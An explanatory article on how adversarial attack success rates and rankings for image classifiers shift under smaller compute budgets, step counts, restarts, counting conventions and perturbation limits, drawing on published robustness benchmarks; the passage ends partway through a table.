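# Rerunning adversarial attack comparisons on a small computing budget: what happens to success rates and rankings

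## What is measured when an attack is rerun, and what does it cost?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. In the most studied case, the input is a photograph, the model is an image classifier, and the alteration is too faint for a person to notice. An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for such alterations. Researchers keep publishing new attacks, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a hundred from a single branch of the field. Researchers who propose a new attack normally report that it succeeds more often than some existing attacks, which are called baselines.

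These reports are hard to compare. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, put 102 attack implementations through one common test because earlier comparisons had used different models, code and amounts of computation. A rerun adds another set of conditions, usually a more limited one, since a group with a single graphics card has to cut back on something. Whether the attacks keep their ranking depends on what the group cuts and what it counts as a success.

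Almost every comparison fixes a perturbation limit, written ε, which is the largest change the attack may make. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the most common version for images, in which no pixel value may change by more than ε. Digital images usually store each value on a scale from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight brightness levels. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder.

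### What the attacker has access to

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. A transfer attack needs neither. The attacker computes the altered image on another model, the surrogate, and then tries it on the target in the hope that both make the same mistake. In a query attack, the attacker repeatedly submits an image to the target and adjusts it based on the output. Wang and colleagues divide these into score-based attacks, which use the numerical score for each class, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. Querying is slow, and Carlini and colleagues note that more than 100,000 queries is not unusual.

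The same attack can look strong or nearly harmless depending on the attacker's access to the network. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 87.3% of the unaltered test images correctly. A seven-step attack with a limit of 8/255 cut that to 50.0% when computed on the network itself, and to 64.2% when computed on a second copy trained separately in the same way. When the surrogate was a copy trained only on ordinary images, accuracy fell only to 86.0%.

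### The one-step attack and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which needs only one gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, x′ is the altered image, and θ is the model's weights, which stay fixed. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓ L has one entry per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function replaces each entry with +1 or −1, so each pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

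Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes are enough. The model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε·m·n. An image has many thousands of values, so the tiny shifts add up. Over short distances, neural networks are close enough to linear that the same method works on them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the images that FGSM had altered, with ε at a quarter of the full brightness range.

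Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The raised t is the step number, not a power. α is the step size. Π is the projection, which for this kind of limit means clipping any pixel value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues used steps of two brightness levels with a limit of eight. The run starts at a random point within the limit, and a restart repeats the whole run from another random point. The attack counts as successful on an image if any run succeeds. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced the FAB attack, explains that restarts explore more of the space around the image, which matters most against models trained to resist attacks.

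FGSM is the special case with one step of size ε from the original image. Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM's inventors never meant it as a strong test of a model.

### Success rate and robust accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. This definition leaves open which inputs to count in the total and, most importantly, how to treat images that the model already misclassifies before the attack.

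Some studies count an attack as successful only when it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on the audio input of models that also process video and text, does this so that the model's ordinary errors do not inflate the rate. *SAIPAS* (2025), on radar images, uses the same rule. But *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) divides the number of wrong labels after the attack by the number of all test signals, and Wang and colleagues also count every wrong label. AttackBench counts an input that the model already misclassifies as a success at zero distance. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, count every changed prediction, even if the original prediction was wrong.

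For example, suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 400 of those. Of the 200 images that were wrong from the start, 30 move to another wrong label, 10 become correct by accident, and 160 keep their label. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports actual cases of images that the model misclassified at first and got right under attack.

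| What counts as a success | Successes | Out of | Success rate | Convention of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before, wrong after | 400 | 800 | 50% | *SoundBreak*, *SAIPAS* |
| Wrong after | 590 | 1,000 | 59% | Wang and colleagues |
| Wrong before or after | 600 | 1,000 | 60% | Cinà and colleagues |
| Label changed | 440 | 1,000 | 44% | Djilani and colleagues |

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the limit. Zero perturbation is within the limit, so an image that the model misclassifies before the attack never counts as robust. In the example, robust accuracy under this attack is 40%, which is one minus the third row of the table.

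On real models, the choice of which images to count can change the success rate substantially. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a robust classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The classifier was right on 63.4% of unaltered images and on 27.6% under attack. The attack's success rate is therefore 72.4% of all images, or 56.5% of those the model first got right. The choice matters most for robust models, because training for robustness tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that this loss is still substantial in recent models.

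For two attacks on the same model and the same images, the first and third conventions always give the same order. If c is the model's accuracy on unaltered images and s is the success rate among those it classifies correctly, the rate over all images is (1 − c) + c·s, which rises whenever s rises. The better attack's lead is multiplied by c. When rates are averaged over several models, however, the order can change. Suppose one model has 95% accuracy and another has 60%. Among correctly classified images, attack A succeeds on 70% and 50%, and attack B on 62% and 60%, so B leads on average by 61% to 60%. Over all images, A leads by 70.8% to 70.0%, because this count gives less weight to success rates on the less accurate model. A rerun therefore has to count successes the same way as the original before its results can be used to check the original's ranking.

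### The cost of a run

Nearly all the computation goes into passes through the model. A forward pass runs the model on an image and yields its output; a backward pass then works out the gradient. The number of passes is

inputs × steps × restarts × passes per step

PGD uses one forward and one backward pass per image at each step. Attacking 1,000 images with 20 steps and one run per image therefore takes 20,000 forward and 20,000 backward passes. With 100 steps and five runs per image, it takes 500,000 of each, 25 times as many. A graphics card can process many images in parallel, which saves time but doesn't change the number of passes per image.

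The last factor, the number of passes per step, varies more than people expect. FAB needs two forward passes and one backward pass at every step. Some transfer attacks average the gradient over several altered copies of the image, and each copy needs its own passes. Croce and Hein similarly averaged 20 gradients at each step when attacking models with random components. At that rate, a 100-step run over 1,000 images takes two million passes in each direction. Deciding when two attacks use equal computation is a separate problem when their steps differ this much.

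AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's suite of four attacks, illustrates how much compute a thorough test requires. It first runs an improved version of PGD for 100 steps. It then runs a second PGD variant and FAB, each with 100 steps for each of nine different wrong labels, and finally an attack that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries. An image that survives all four attacks requires roughly 7,800 forward and 1,900 backward passes. Each attack runs only on images that the previous ones failed to break, so images that fail early need far fewer passes, and robust models take more compute to test. These figures are for one suite and one target model, and a full comparison multiplies them by the number of models.

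### What people cut

When hardware is limited, the obvious ways to reduce computation are to use fewer steps, restarts or image copies per step. Each makes the attack search less and may also change how it searches. Wang and colleagues, for instance, ran their untargeted attacks for ten steps of 1.6/255 with a perturbation limit of 16/255. A basic iterative attack that starts from the original image and keeps that step size can move a pixel by at most 8/255 in five steps, so halving the number of steps without increasing the step size also halves the effective perturbation limit. The improved PGD in AutoAttack sets its step sizes based on the total number of steps, so a 25-step run is not the same as the first 25 steps of a 100-step run.

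Restarting an attack can lower measured accuracy as much as adding steps. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy under a single 40-step run of PGD. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with a single 100-step run and to 90.4% with 20 runs of 40 steps. With 20 runs of 100 steps, it fell to 89.3%, which took 50 times as much computation as the single 40-step run.

Using fewer test images does not change what each attack does to the remaining images, but it makes the measured success rate less certain. The smaller test estimates the success rate on the full set only if its images are chosen at random rather than by hand. Dropping baselines does not affect the remaining attacks either, but it supports a narrower claim, because the best attack of three may be the fourth best of ten. Wang and colleagues found that some published methods failed to beat established baselines when all ran under the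 same settings.

Using a smaller target model changes what is being attacked but leaves the attack procedure the same. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks withstood one-step attacks better, even without any special training, so FGSM, a one-step attack, may have a higher success rate on a small stand-in than on the original model. In a transfer attack, the surrogate model is part of the attack, so using a smaller one produces different adversarial images.

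### Why a failed attack proves so little

Anyone with the image and the model can verify a successful adversarial example by checking that no pixel changed by more than the allowed amount and running one forward pass to confirm that the model mislabels the image. The example is valid regardless of how long the search took or how inefficient it was.

A failed search does not prove that an image is safe, because the attack may have had too few steps, a bad step size or a bug. Computing the true robust accuracy is infeasible for networks of any useful size, so, as Croce and colleagues explain, an attack gives only an upper bound on it. Similarly, the measured success rate is a lower bound on the highest rate possible. Methods that prove images safe give lower bounds on robust accuracy, but these are often far below the true value.

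Croce and Hein's results show how loose the bound from one attack can be. A defence by Pang and colleagues was right on 93.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. One of the two PGD variants in AutoAttack reduced its accuracy only to 89.5%, while the other reduced it to zero. On a different defence, they found that PGD failed because the model was so confident that almost every entry of its gradients was computed as exactly zero, which left PGD no direction to follow. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made the attack work.

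Simple mistakes in an evaluation do the same damage. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examined a defence whose original evaluation showed the model doing better against 100 steps of PGD than against one step of FGSM, a strong hint that something in the longer attack was broken. Careful testing by a defence's inventors is not enough either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used known techniques to get past all thirteen published defences they examined, nearly all of which had already faced attacks designed for them.

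A ranking of attacks has the same weakness. Saying that attack A beats attack B means that A found adversarial examples where B did not. A's successes can be checked image by image, but B's failures hold only for the steps, restarts and code used in those runs. If a shortened rerun gives B a lower success rate than the original paper did, B may still be as good as reported when run at full length. If the rerun gives B a higher rate on the same model and images, with the same limit and way of counting, then the published figure understated B, regardless of the hardware used for either run.

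## What happens to the success rate when an attack gets fewer steps?

Suppose a group reruns a white-box attack with 10 steps instead of the original paper's 100, keeping the model, images and perturbation limit the same. If the short run matches the first 10 steps of the long one, and a success at any step counts, the success rate can only fall or stay the same. Transfer attacks are an exception, because extra steps on the surrogate sometimes lower success on the target. How far the white-box success rate falls depends on how quickly the attack converges, meaning how soon further steps stop changing the result. The same attack may converge within a few steps on one model and need hundreds on another. Cutting every attack to the same number of steps can therefore weaken some far more than others.

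### How many steps an attack needs

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recorded the average loss over 20 steps of PGD on three networks. The loss climbed rapidly on the network with ordinary training and much more slowly on the two that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) ran PGD for 1 to 200 steps on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Robust accuracy kept falling as the steps increased, and it was consistently lower at 100 steps than at 20.

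The number of steps an attack needs varies widely between images, which an average does not show. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) counted the steps for each image on twelve robust models in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. They allowed PGD up to 1,000 steps, each a quarter of the perturbation limit. Among the images on which PGD succeeded, the median was two or three steps on every model. Three such steps can move a pixel by at most three quarters of the limit, so at least half of the successes did not need the full perturbation.

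Most of the remaining successes also came early. On the five ImageNet models, they took fewer than four steps on average, so at most 3% of them came after step 100. On one model for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the median was two steps but the average was eight, because a few images took much longer. Doldo and colleagues note that some images need thousands of steps.

A failed run usually doesn't prove that more steps would also fail, but in some cases it does. PGD with a fixed step size often starts to cycle. A step carries a pixel past the edge of the allowed range, the projection puts it back, and the attack returns to an image it has already visited. The next step depends only on the current image, so the run repeats the same images forever. Stopping at the first repetition therefore gives exactly the same robust accuracy as completing all 1,000 steps.

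The number of steps before a run repeats an image varies widely. On four of the CIFAR models, half of the failed runs had done so by about step 40. On two others, most runs had still not repeated an image at step 1,000. A cycle rules out success only for that starting point and step size, so another run on the same image may succeed.

### Step size can cap a short run

A short run with small steps may be unable to reach the perturbation limit. If each step is 1/255 and the limit is 8/255, five steps from the original image can move at most 5/255.

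A random start does not solve this. Each pixel then starts between −8/255 and +8/255 from its original value, and only the 5 in 16 that start within 5/255 of the edge they are moving toward can reach it.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed an odd result in the original evaluation of a defence built from several diverse networks. The basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start, tended to do better than PGD, even though a random start usually makes an attack stronger over repeated runs. The small number of steps may explain this. The evaluation used ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit, and Tramèr and colleagues considered this too few to converge. Ten such steps can take a pixel from its original value exactly to the limit. From a random start, half of the pixels cannot get there, and a pixel that moves the same way at every step ends up, on average, at three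 quarters of the limit.

Small steps can even make PGD weaker than FGSM, which takes a single full-size step. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found this on tabular cybersecurity data. PGD took ten steps throughout, and increasing only the step size made it steadily stronger until it overtook FGSM.

### The case of adversarial logit pairing

In 2018, a prominent defence called adversarial logit pairing (ALP) lost nearly all of its measured accuracy when other researchers ran PGD for longer. ALP, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, adds a penalty to adversarial training when a network's logits for an image differ from those for its attacked version. Logits are the raw scores a network gives each class before it turns them into probabilities. The penalty is meant to teach the network that both versions show the same thing.

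Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks with a limit of 16/255. Their own version of ordinary adversarial training reached 3.9%, and the best earlier defence reached 1.5%. The attacks in these tests took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. At that step size, a pixel needs eight steps to move from its original value to the limit, which leaves two for further search.

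Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the models that the method's inventors had released. The released code ran the attack for 20 steps by default, and accuracy dropped significantly when they raised this to 100. They then ran their own version of PGD until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. The models labeled only 0.6% of the images correctly, and the attack produced the specific wrong label it targeted on 98.6%.

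In plots of the loss around individual images, the surface was sometimes bumpier for the ALP network than for an ordinary network, and PGD needed more steps to climb it. With enough steps, PGD reduced both networks to roughly 0% accuracy at this limit. The ALP network's apparent robustness in the short test was largely due to PGD's slow convergence.

The inventors accepted the result but said their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. The fall from 27.9% to 0.6% therefore combines the effects of a longer attack and a different model.

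In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by running short and long attacks on the same networks. One was an ALP model that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Mosbach and colleagues also tested logit squeezing, a related method that penalises large logits. The table gives the remaining accuracy on 1,000 random test images.

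| Model | Short run | Longer run with larger steps | Same, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, ALP | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the short run used 10 steps of 2/255 and the longer run used 400 steps of 4/255. The last column shows the results of repeating the longer run from 100 random starts. On MNIST, the short run used 40 steps of 2.55/255 and the longer run used 200 steps of 50/255, with 10,000 starts in the last column.

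ALP appeared to beat adversarial training by 6.3 points under the ten-step attack, but lost by 12.7 points in the most thorough test. The ten-step attack missed many more adversarial examples on the ALP model, which reversed the order of the two defences. Mosbach and colleagues changed the step size along with the number of steps, so the middle column does not separate the two effects. The last two columns differ only in the number of restarts.

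These are rankings of defences, but a ranking of attacks carries the same risk. If one of two attacks converges more slowly on a model like this, a short test will understate its success rate more than the other's.

### What restarts add

If one run from a random starting point fools the model on a given image with probability p, the chance that at least one of r independent runs does so is

1 − (1 − p)ʳ

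When p is 1%, a single run almost always fails, but the chance that at least one run succeeds is 63% with 100 runs and more than 99% with 500. If p is zero, restarts don't help. They help most on models where many images have a small but nonzero chance of success per run. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss from 10,000 starts on single MNIST images and found some images where only a few starts led to a high loss. This fits the table, where restarts lowered logit squeezing's score by 34 points and adversarial training's by less than five.

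On other models, restarts hardly affect the ranking. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of features, by a robustness measure based on ten-step PGD. The rankings with one restart and with five had a Spearman correlation above 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. This is again a ranking of models under one attack, and extra restarts could still help one attack more than another if the two depend on luck to different degrees.

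Tramèr and colleagues write that attacking each image several times can often lower accuracy by ten points or more. They were commenting on the original tests of k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can make the output jump. Those tests used 20 to 40 steps and attacked each image only once.

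In this case, adding steps was not enough. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and successes seemed to come by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the image at every step. With 100 steps, this attack cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. It uses two million gradients per image, which few groups with one graphics card could compute for a full test set.

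### The last perturbation or the best one

A run of 100 steps produces 100 altered images, and the program has to choose one to return. The simplest choice is the last, but a step can undo an earlier success, particularly when the attack bounces between the edges of the allowed range. An image that fools the model at step 12 may no longer do so at step 20, so a program that checks only the final image can report a lower success rate after more steps.

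*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) explains that AttackBench records the best perturbation found during a run, whereas many attack libraries return the final one. Doldo and colleagues point out that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries does not check for success during the run.

The "best" image should be one that the model labels wrongly, which is not always the one with the highest loss. Suppose that for one image the model gives the correct class a probability of 40% and two other classes 30% each. The label is still correct, and the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, is 0.92. For another image, the correct class has 45% and one wrong class has 55%. The attack has succeeded, although the loss is only 0.80. A program that keeps the highest-loss image would discard the successful one.

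Counting a success at any step can help an already strong attack. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence that combines several networks through error-correcting codes. They first reduced its accuracy from a reported 57% to below 20% by removing numerically unstable operations and changing the loss. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, ran every attack five times and accepted a success at any of the 100 steps. Accuracy fell below 5%, though they did not measure how much each of these changes contributed.

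### A step size that adjusts itself

No single step size suits every model. Croce and Hein ran PGD with three step sizes on the defences they re-evaluated in 2020, each time with 100 steps and five restarts. The table shows the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 defences, where lower means a stronger attack. The last column is for Auto-PGD (APGD), their version of PGD that sets its own step size.

| Defence by | PGD, steps of ε/10 | PGD, steps of ε/4 | PGD, steps of 2ε | APGD |
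|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.0% | 61.9% | 63.2% | 61.5% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | 44.5% | 45.6% | 48.8% | 43.3% |
| Zhang and Wang | 67.4% | 66.8% | 57.3% | 62.0% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 17.0% | 13.8% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

On the first defence, step size makes little difference. On the last, accuracy under attack is almost four times as high with steps of ε/10 as with steps of 2ε, even with 500 steps per image. A baseline attack with a badly chosen step size can therefore look weak even when it runs for many steps.

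With APGD, the user chooses only the number of steps. The step size starts at 2ε, large enough to carry a pixel from one edge of the allowed range to the other. At certain checkpoints, the algorithm halves it under either of two conditions:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The highest loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

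After each halving of the step size, the search returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Each update also keeps a quarter of the previous movement, a technique called momentum. The large early steps explore the whole allowed range, and the small later ones refine the best point found.

In a 100-step run, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With a limit of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and can't reach 1/255 before step 70. In a 25-step run, the first checkpoint comes at step 6 and the fourth at step 18. A 100-step run stopped at step 20 is therefore still taking steps of 16/255, and is probably weaker than a run planned for 20 steps.

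Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, which used the three step sizes with and without momentum. With the standard loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. The average gain was small: robust accuracy was 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the best single version of PGD. APGD mainly helps by avoiding the large errors that a poor step size causes on particular models. It lost mainly on models where steps of 2ε worked best, such as Zhang and Wang's. Croce and Hein suspect that gradients on these models are a poor guide and that very large steps work because they make the search partly random.

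### What AutoAttack found in 2020

APGD deals with the step size, but an attack can also fail because its loss is unsuitable. AutoAttack therefore runs APGD with two losses. One is the standard loss, whose gradient can vanish when a model is very confident. The other is the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_other is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so a model cannot weaken the attack just by producing larger logits. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss in its APGD runs against nine wrong labels. Its gradient-free attack, Square Attack, is a random search.

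Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers without adjusting it to any of them. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of the 49 models without random components. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher. The original evaluation of that model used 200 steps and 180 restarts, far more computation than AutoAttack uses.

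Using too few steps explains only part of these gaps. APGD with the standard loss found lower accuracy under attack than the original paper reported on just 21 of the 49 models, while the version with the targeted DLR loss did so on 45. Zhang and Wang had reported 60.6% for their defence. One 100-step run of APGD with the standard loss left accuracy at 64.4%, which would have seemed to confirm the claim. Five untargeted runs with the DLR loss reduced it to 49.0%, and nine targeted runs reduced it to 37.3%. A rerun with enough steps to converge can still greatly overstate a model's robustness if it uses the wrong loss.

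### Do the curves cross?

Some attacks change places in the ranking when they get fewer steps. Croce and Hein plotted APGD runs planned for between 25 and 1,000 steps on four robust models. In the longer runs, the loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, so the curves crossed. The PGD runs tended to level off early. Taking every attack's result at step 20 of a long run therefore favours attacks that improve quickly and then stop improving.

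Recent evidence on crossings between established attacks is more limited. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, plotted accuracy against computation for PGD and the related attacks I-FGSM, which repeats FGSM in small steps, and MI-FGSM, which adds momentum. They compared these with a new version of PGD that saves computation by reusing a layer's earlier output when its input has barely changed. They ran the tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with computation capped at 20 full steps.

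The new attack was ahead at every computing budget, and its lead was largest at the smallest one. MI-FGSM was the strongest of the three older attacks but weakened sharply with fewer steps, so it may have fallen behind the other two in the shortest runs. Hou and colleagues kept every setting from the original papers except the number of steps. Any baseline with a fixed step size may therefore have been unable to reach the perturbation limit in a short run, which would exaggerate the new attack's lead.

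With 500 steps per image, Doldo and colleagues found that plain PGD left lower robust accuracy than APGD on five of seven CIFAR models, in four cases by 7 to 11 points. This contradicts Croce and Hein's results. Both papers tested the defence by Carmon and colleagues, and their PGD results nearly match, at 62.0% and 61.9% robust accuracy. For APGD, however, Doldo and colleagues report 69.4%, whereas Croce and Hein measured 61.5% with the same total number of steps and 61.7% with only 100.

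Giving an attack five times as many steps should not make it almost eight points worse, so a fault or an unnoticed difference in settings is the likelier explanation. Cinà and colleagues found that such problems can have large effects on APGD. It scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another, on a scale where 100% means matching the best result from all the attacks tested. Doldo and colleagues found PGD and APGD within about a point of each other on three models, and APGD was ahead on two of them.

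## How does the perturbation limit change which attack looks strongest?

Two groups can run the same attacks on the same model for the same number of steps, make no mistakes, and still rank the attacks differently because one allows changes of up to 4/255 and the other up to 8/255. An attack that needs very small changes for some images and large ones for the rest can rank higher at 4/255, while one that needs moderate changes for almost every image can rank higher at 8/255.

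### Success as a curve

For each image, let d be the smallest change with which a given attack fools the model, or zero if the model is wrong from the start. At a perturbation limit ε, the success rate over N images is

S(ε) = (number of images with d ≤ ε) / N

The curve of success rate S against perturbation limit ε rises toward 100%. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plot robust accuracy instead, which gives the same curve upside down.

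In a hypothetical test, two attacks target the same ten images, all of which the model classifies correctly. To fool the model, attack A needs changes of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 brightness levels on five images and 12 on each of the other five. Attack B needs changes of 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 15 levels.

| Perturbation limit | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 50% | 0% |
| 6/255 | 50% | 60% |
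| 8/255 | 50% | 90% |
| 12/255 | 100% | 90% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 100% |

A group that tests at only one perturbation limit will conclude that B is useless if the limit is 4/255 and far ahead of A if it is 8/255. A leads again at 12/255, and the two are level from 15/255 upward.

Summarizing each curve as a single number doesn't settle which attack is stronger. B has the smaller average distance, at 6.9 levels against 7.3 for A. The area under the curve can favor either attack, depending on the largest limit included. Averaged over all limits up to 16/255, the success rate is 54.4% for A and 56.9% for B. Averaged up to 8/255, it is 33.8% for A and 22.5% for B, even though B is 40 points ahead at 8/255 itself. AttackBench bases its optimality score on areas of this kind.

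### Fixed-limit and smallest-change attacks

In 2020, Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, compared 15 attacks on 16 models and separated two ways of posing the attacker's problem:

- Fixed limit: make the loss L(x′, y) as large as possible, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
- Smallest change: make ‖x′ − x‖ as small as possible, subject to the model mislabelling x′.

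The double bars stand for the study's distance measure. FGSM and PGD solve the first problem, and FAB solves the second. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the C&W attack, which also solves the second. C&W minimises a weighted sum of the squared distance and a term that falls as the model's output moves toward a wrong label, and it repeats the search with different weights. DDN, a faster method, by default cuts the allowed distance by 5% after each step that fools the model and raises it by 5% after each step that doesn't.

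One run of a smallest-change attack gives its whole curve, because the images with a distance below each ε can be counted afterward. A fixed-limit attack needs a new run for every ε. A single run of PGD at 16/255 doesn't show which smaller limits would have worked, because PGD often moves many pixels all the way to the limit even when a change of two levels would suffice. Dong and colleagues therefore searched for the smallest successful limit for each image by repeatedly halving the range. Finding it to the nearest level between 1 and 16 takes four runs, or four times the computation of a test at one limit.

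When Dong and colleagues compare fixed-limit and smallest-change attacks at a single ε, they count a smallest-change attack as having failed on any image where its change exceeds ε. This scoring fits the stated goal, but a smallest-change attack may use many of its steps to shrink changes that were already within the limit.

Average distance has a different problem, because it usually covers only the images on which the attack succeeded. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) reports ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. On CIFAR-10, one version of C&W had an average distance of 0.38, while an ℓ2 version of PGD had 0.60. But C&W succeeded on only 87% of the images and PGD on all of them. Within a distance limit of 0.7, PGD succeeded on 84% of the images and C&W on 76%. C&W's average was lower partly because it excluded the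 images on which C&W failed.

### Crossings between published attacks

In *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) set out to explain why correct experiments had reached opposite conclusions about the same attacks. One cause was that the curves of success rate against perturbation size cross. On CIFAR-10, BIM with momentum succeeded more often than plain BIM at smaller ℓ2 distances, but less often at larger ones. The two curves crossed near 100% success, so plain BIM's lead at larger distances can only have been small.

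In results from Dong and colleagues, two attacks tie at one perturbation limit but differ at a larger one. They computed the attacks on one CIFAR-10 model and tested them on an ensemble defence. At 8/255, FGSM and the diverse inputs method (DIM), which randomly resizes the image at each step, both left the defence with 73.4% accuracy. The median change needed to fool the defence was 17/255 for FGSM and 13/255 for DIM. At 15/255, DIM would therefore have fooled it on at least half the images and FGSM on fewer than half.

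Scionis and colleagues recently assembled suites of smallest-change attacks and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 models that they had not used to choose the suites. The limit applied to the largest change in any pixel value. By the area under the whole curve, the new suite matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models. At the standard limits, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, it did so on only five, and AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. Each suite did best on the measure it was designed for. The differences are small, and the new suite used up to 12,000 passes per image, more than AutoAttack needed on any of these models.

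Changing the limit also changes the rankings of defences, often more than those of attacks. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 limits on 20 CIFAR-10 defences, and 17 of them moved at least five places. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES, a form of adversarial training, beat the PGD-based form at a limit of 0.05 (about 13/255) but lost to it at 0.15 (about 38/255).

### Ceilings and floors

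Strong and weak attacks get the same score when the perturbation limit is very generous, because every reasonable attack succeeds on nearly every image, and when it is very strict, because none succeeds. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Dong and colleagues found that BIM, its momentum version and the smallest-change attack DeepFool all reduced accuracy to 0.0% at 8/255. The median change needed was less than one brightness level for all three, so any difference between them would show up only at limits far below 8/255.

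In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet results, iterative FGSM, PGD and C&W all succeeded on 100% of the images with no limit on distance and on 0% with an ℓ2 limit of 1. But their average distances were 4.90, 1.85 and 1.70 respectively, so iterative FGSM needed changes more than twice as large as the other two. Zhang and colleagues note that C&W usually needs more steps than they allowed it.

Researchers still disagree about which limit to use for transfer attacks. Wang and colleagues describe 16/255 as common practice in their 2026 benchmark. A different group, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a limit this large can overstate transfer, because heavy distortion may lower any model's accuracy even if the models share no particular weakness. They prefer untargeted attacks at 4/255. They computed seven attacks on a ResNet-50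 and tested them on three networks of other designs, using 500 images that every model classified correctly before the attacks. The table gives the average success rate across the three target networks.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |
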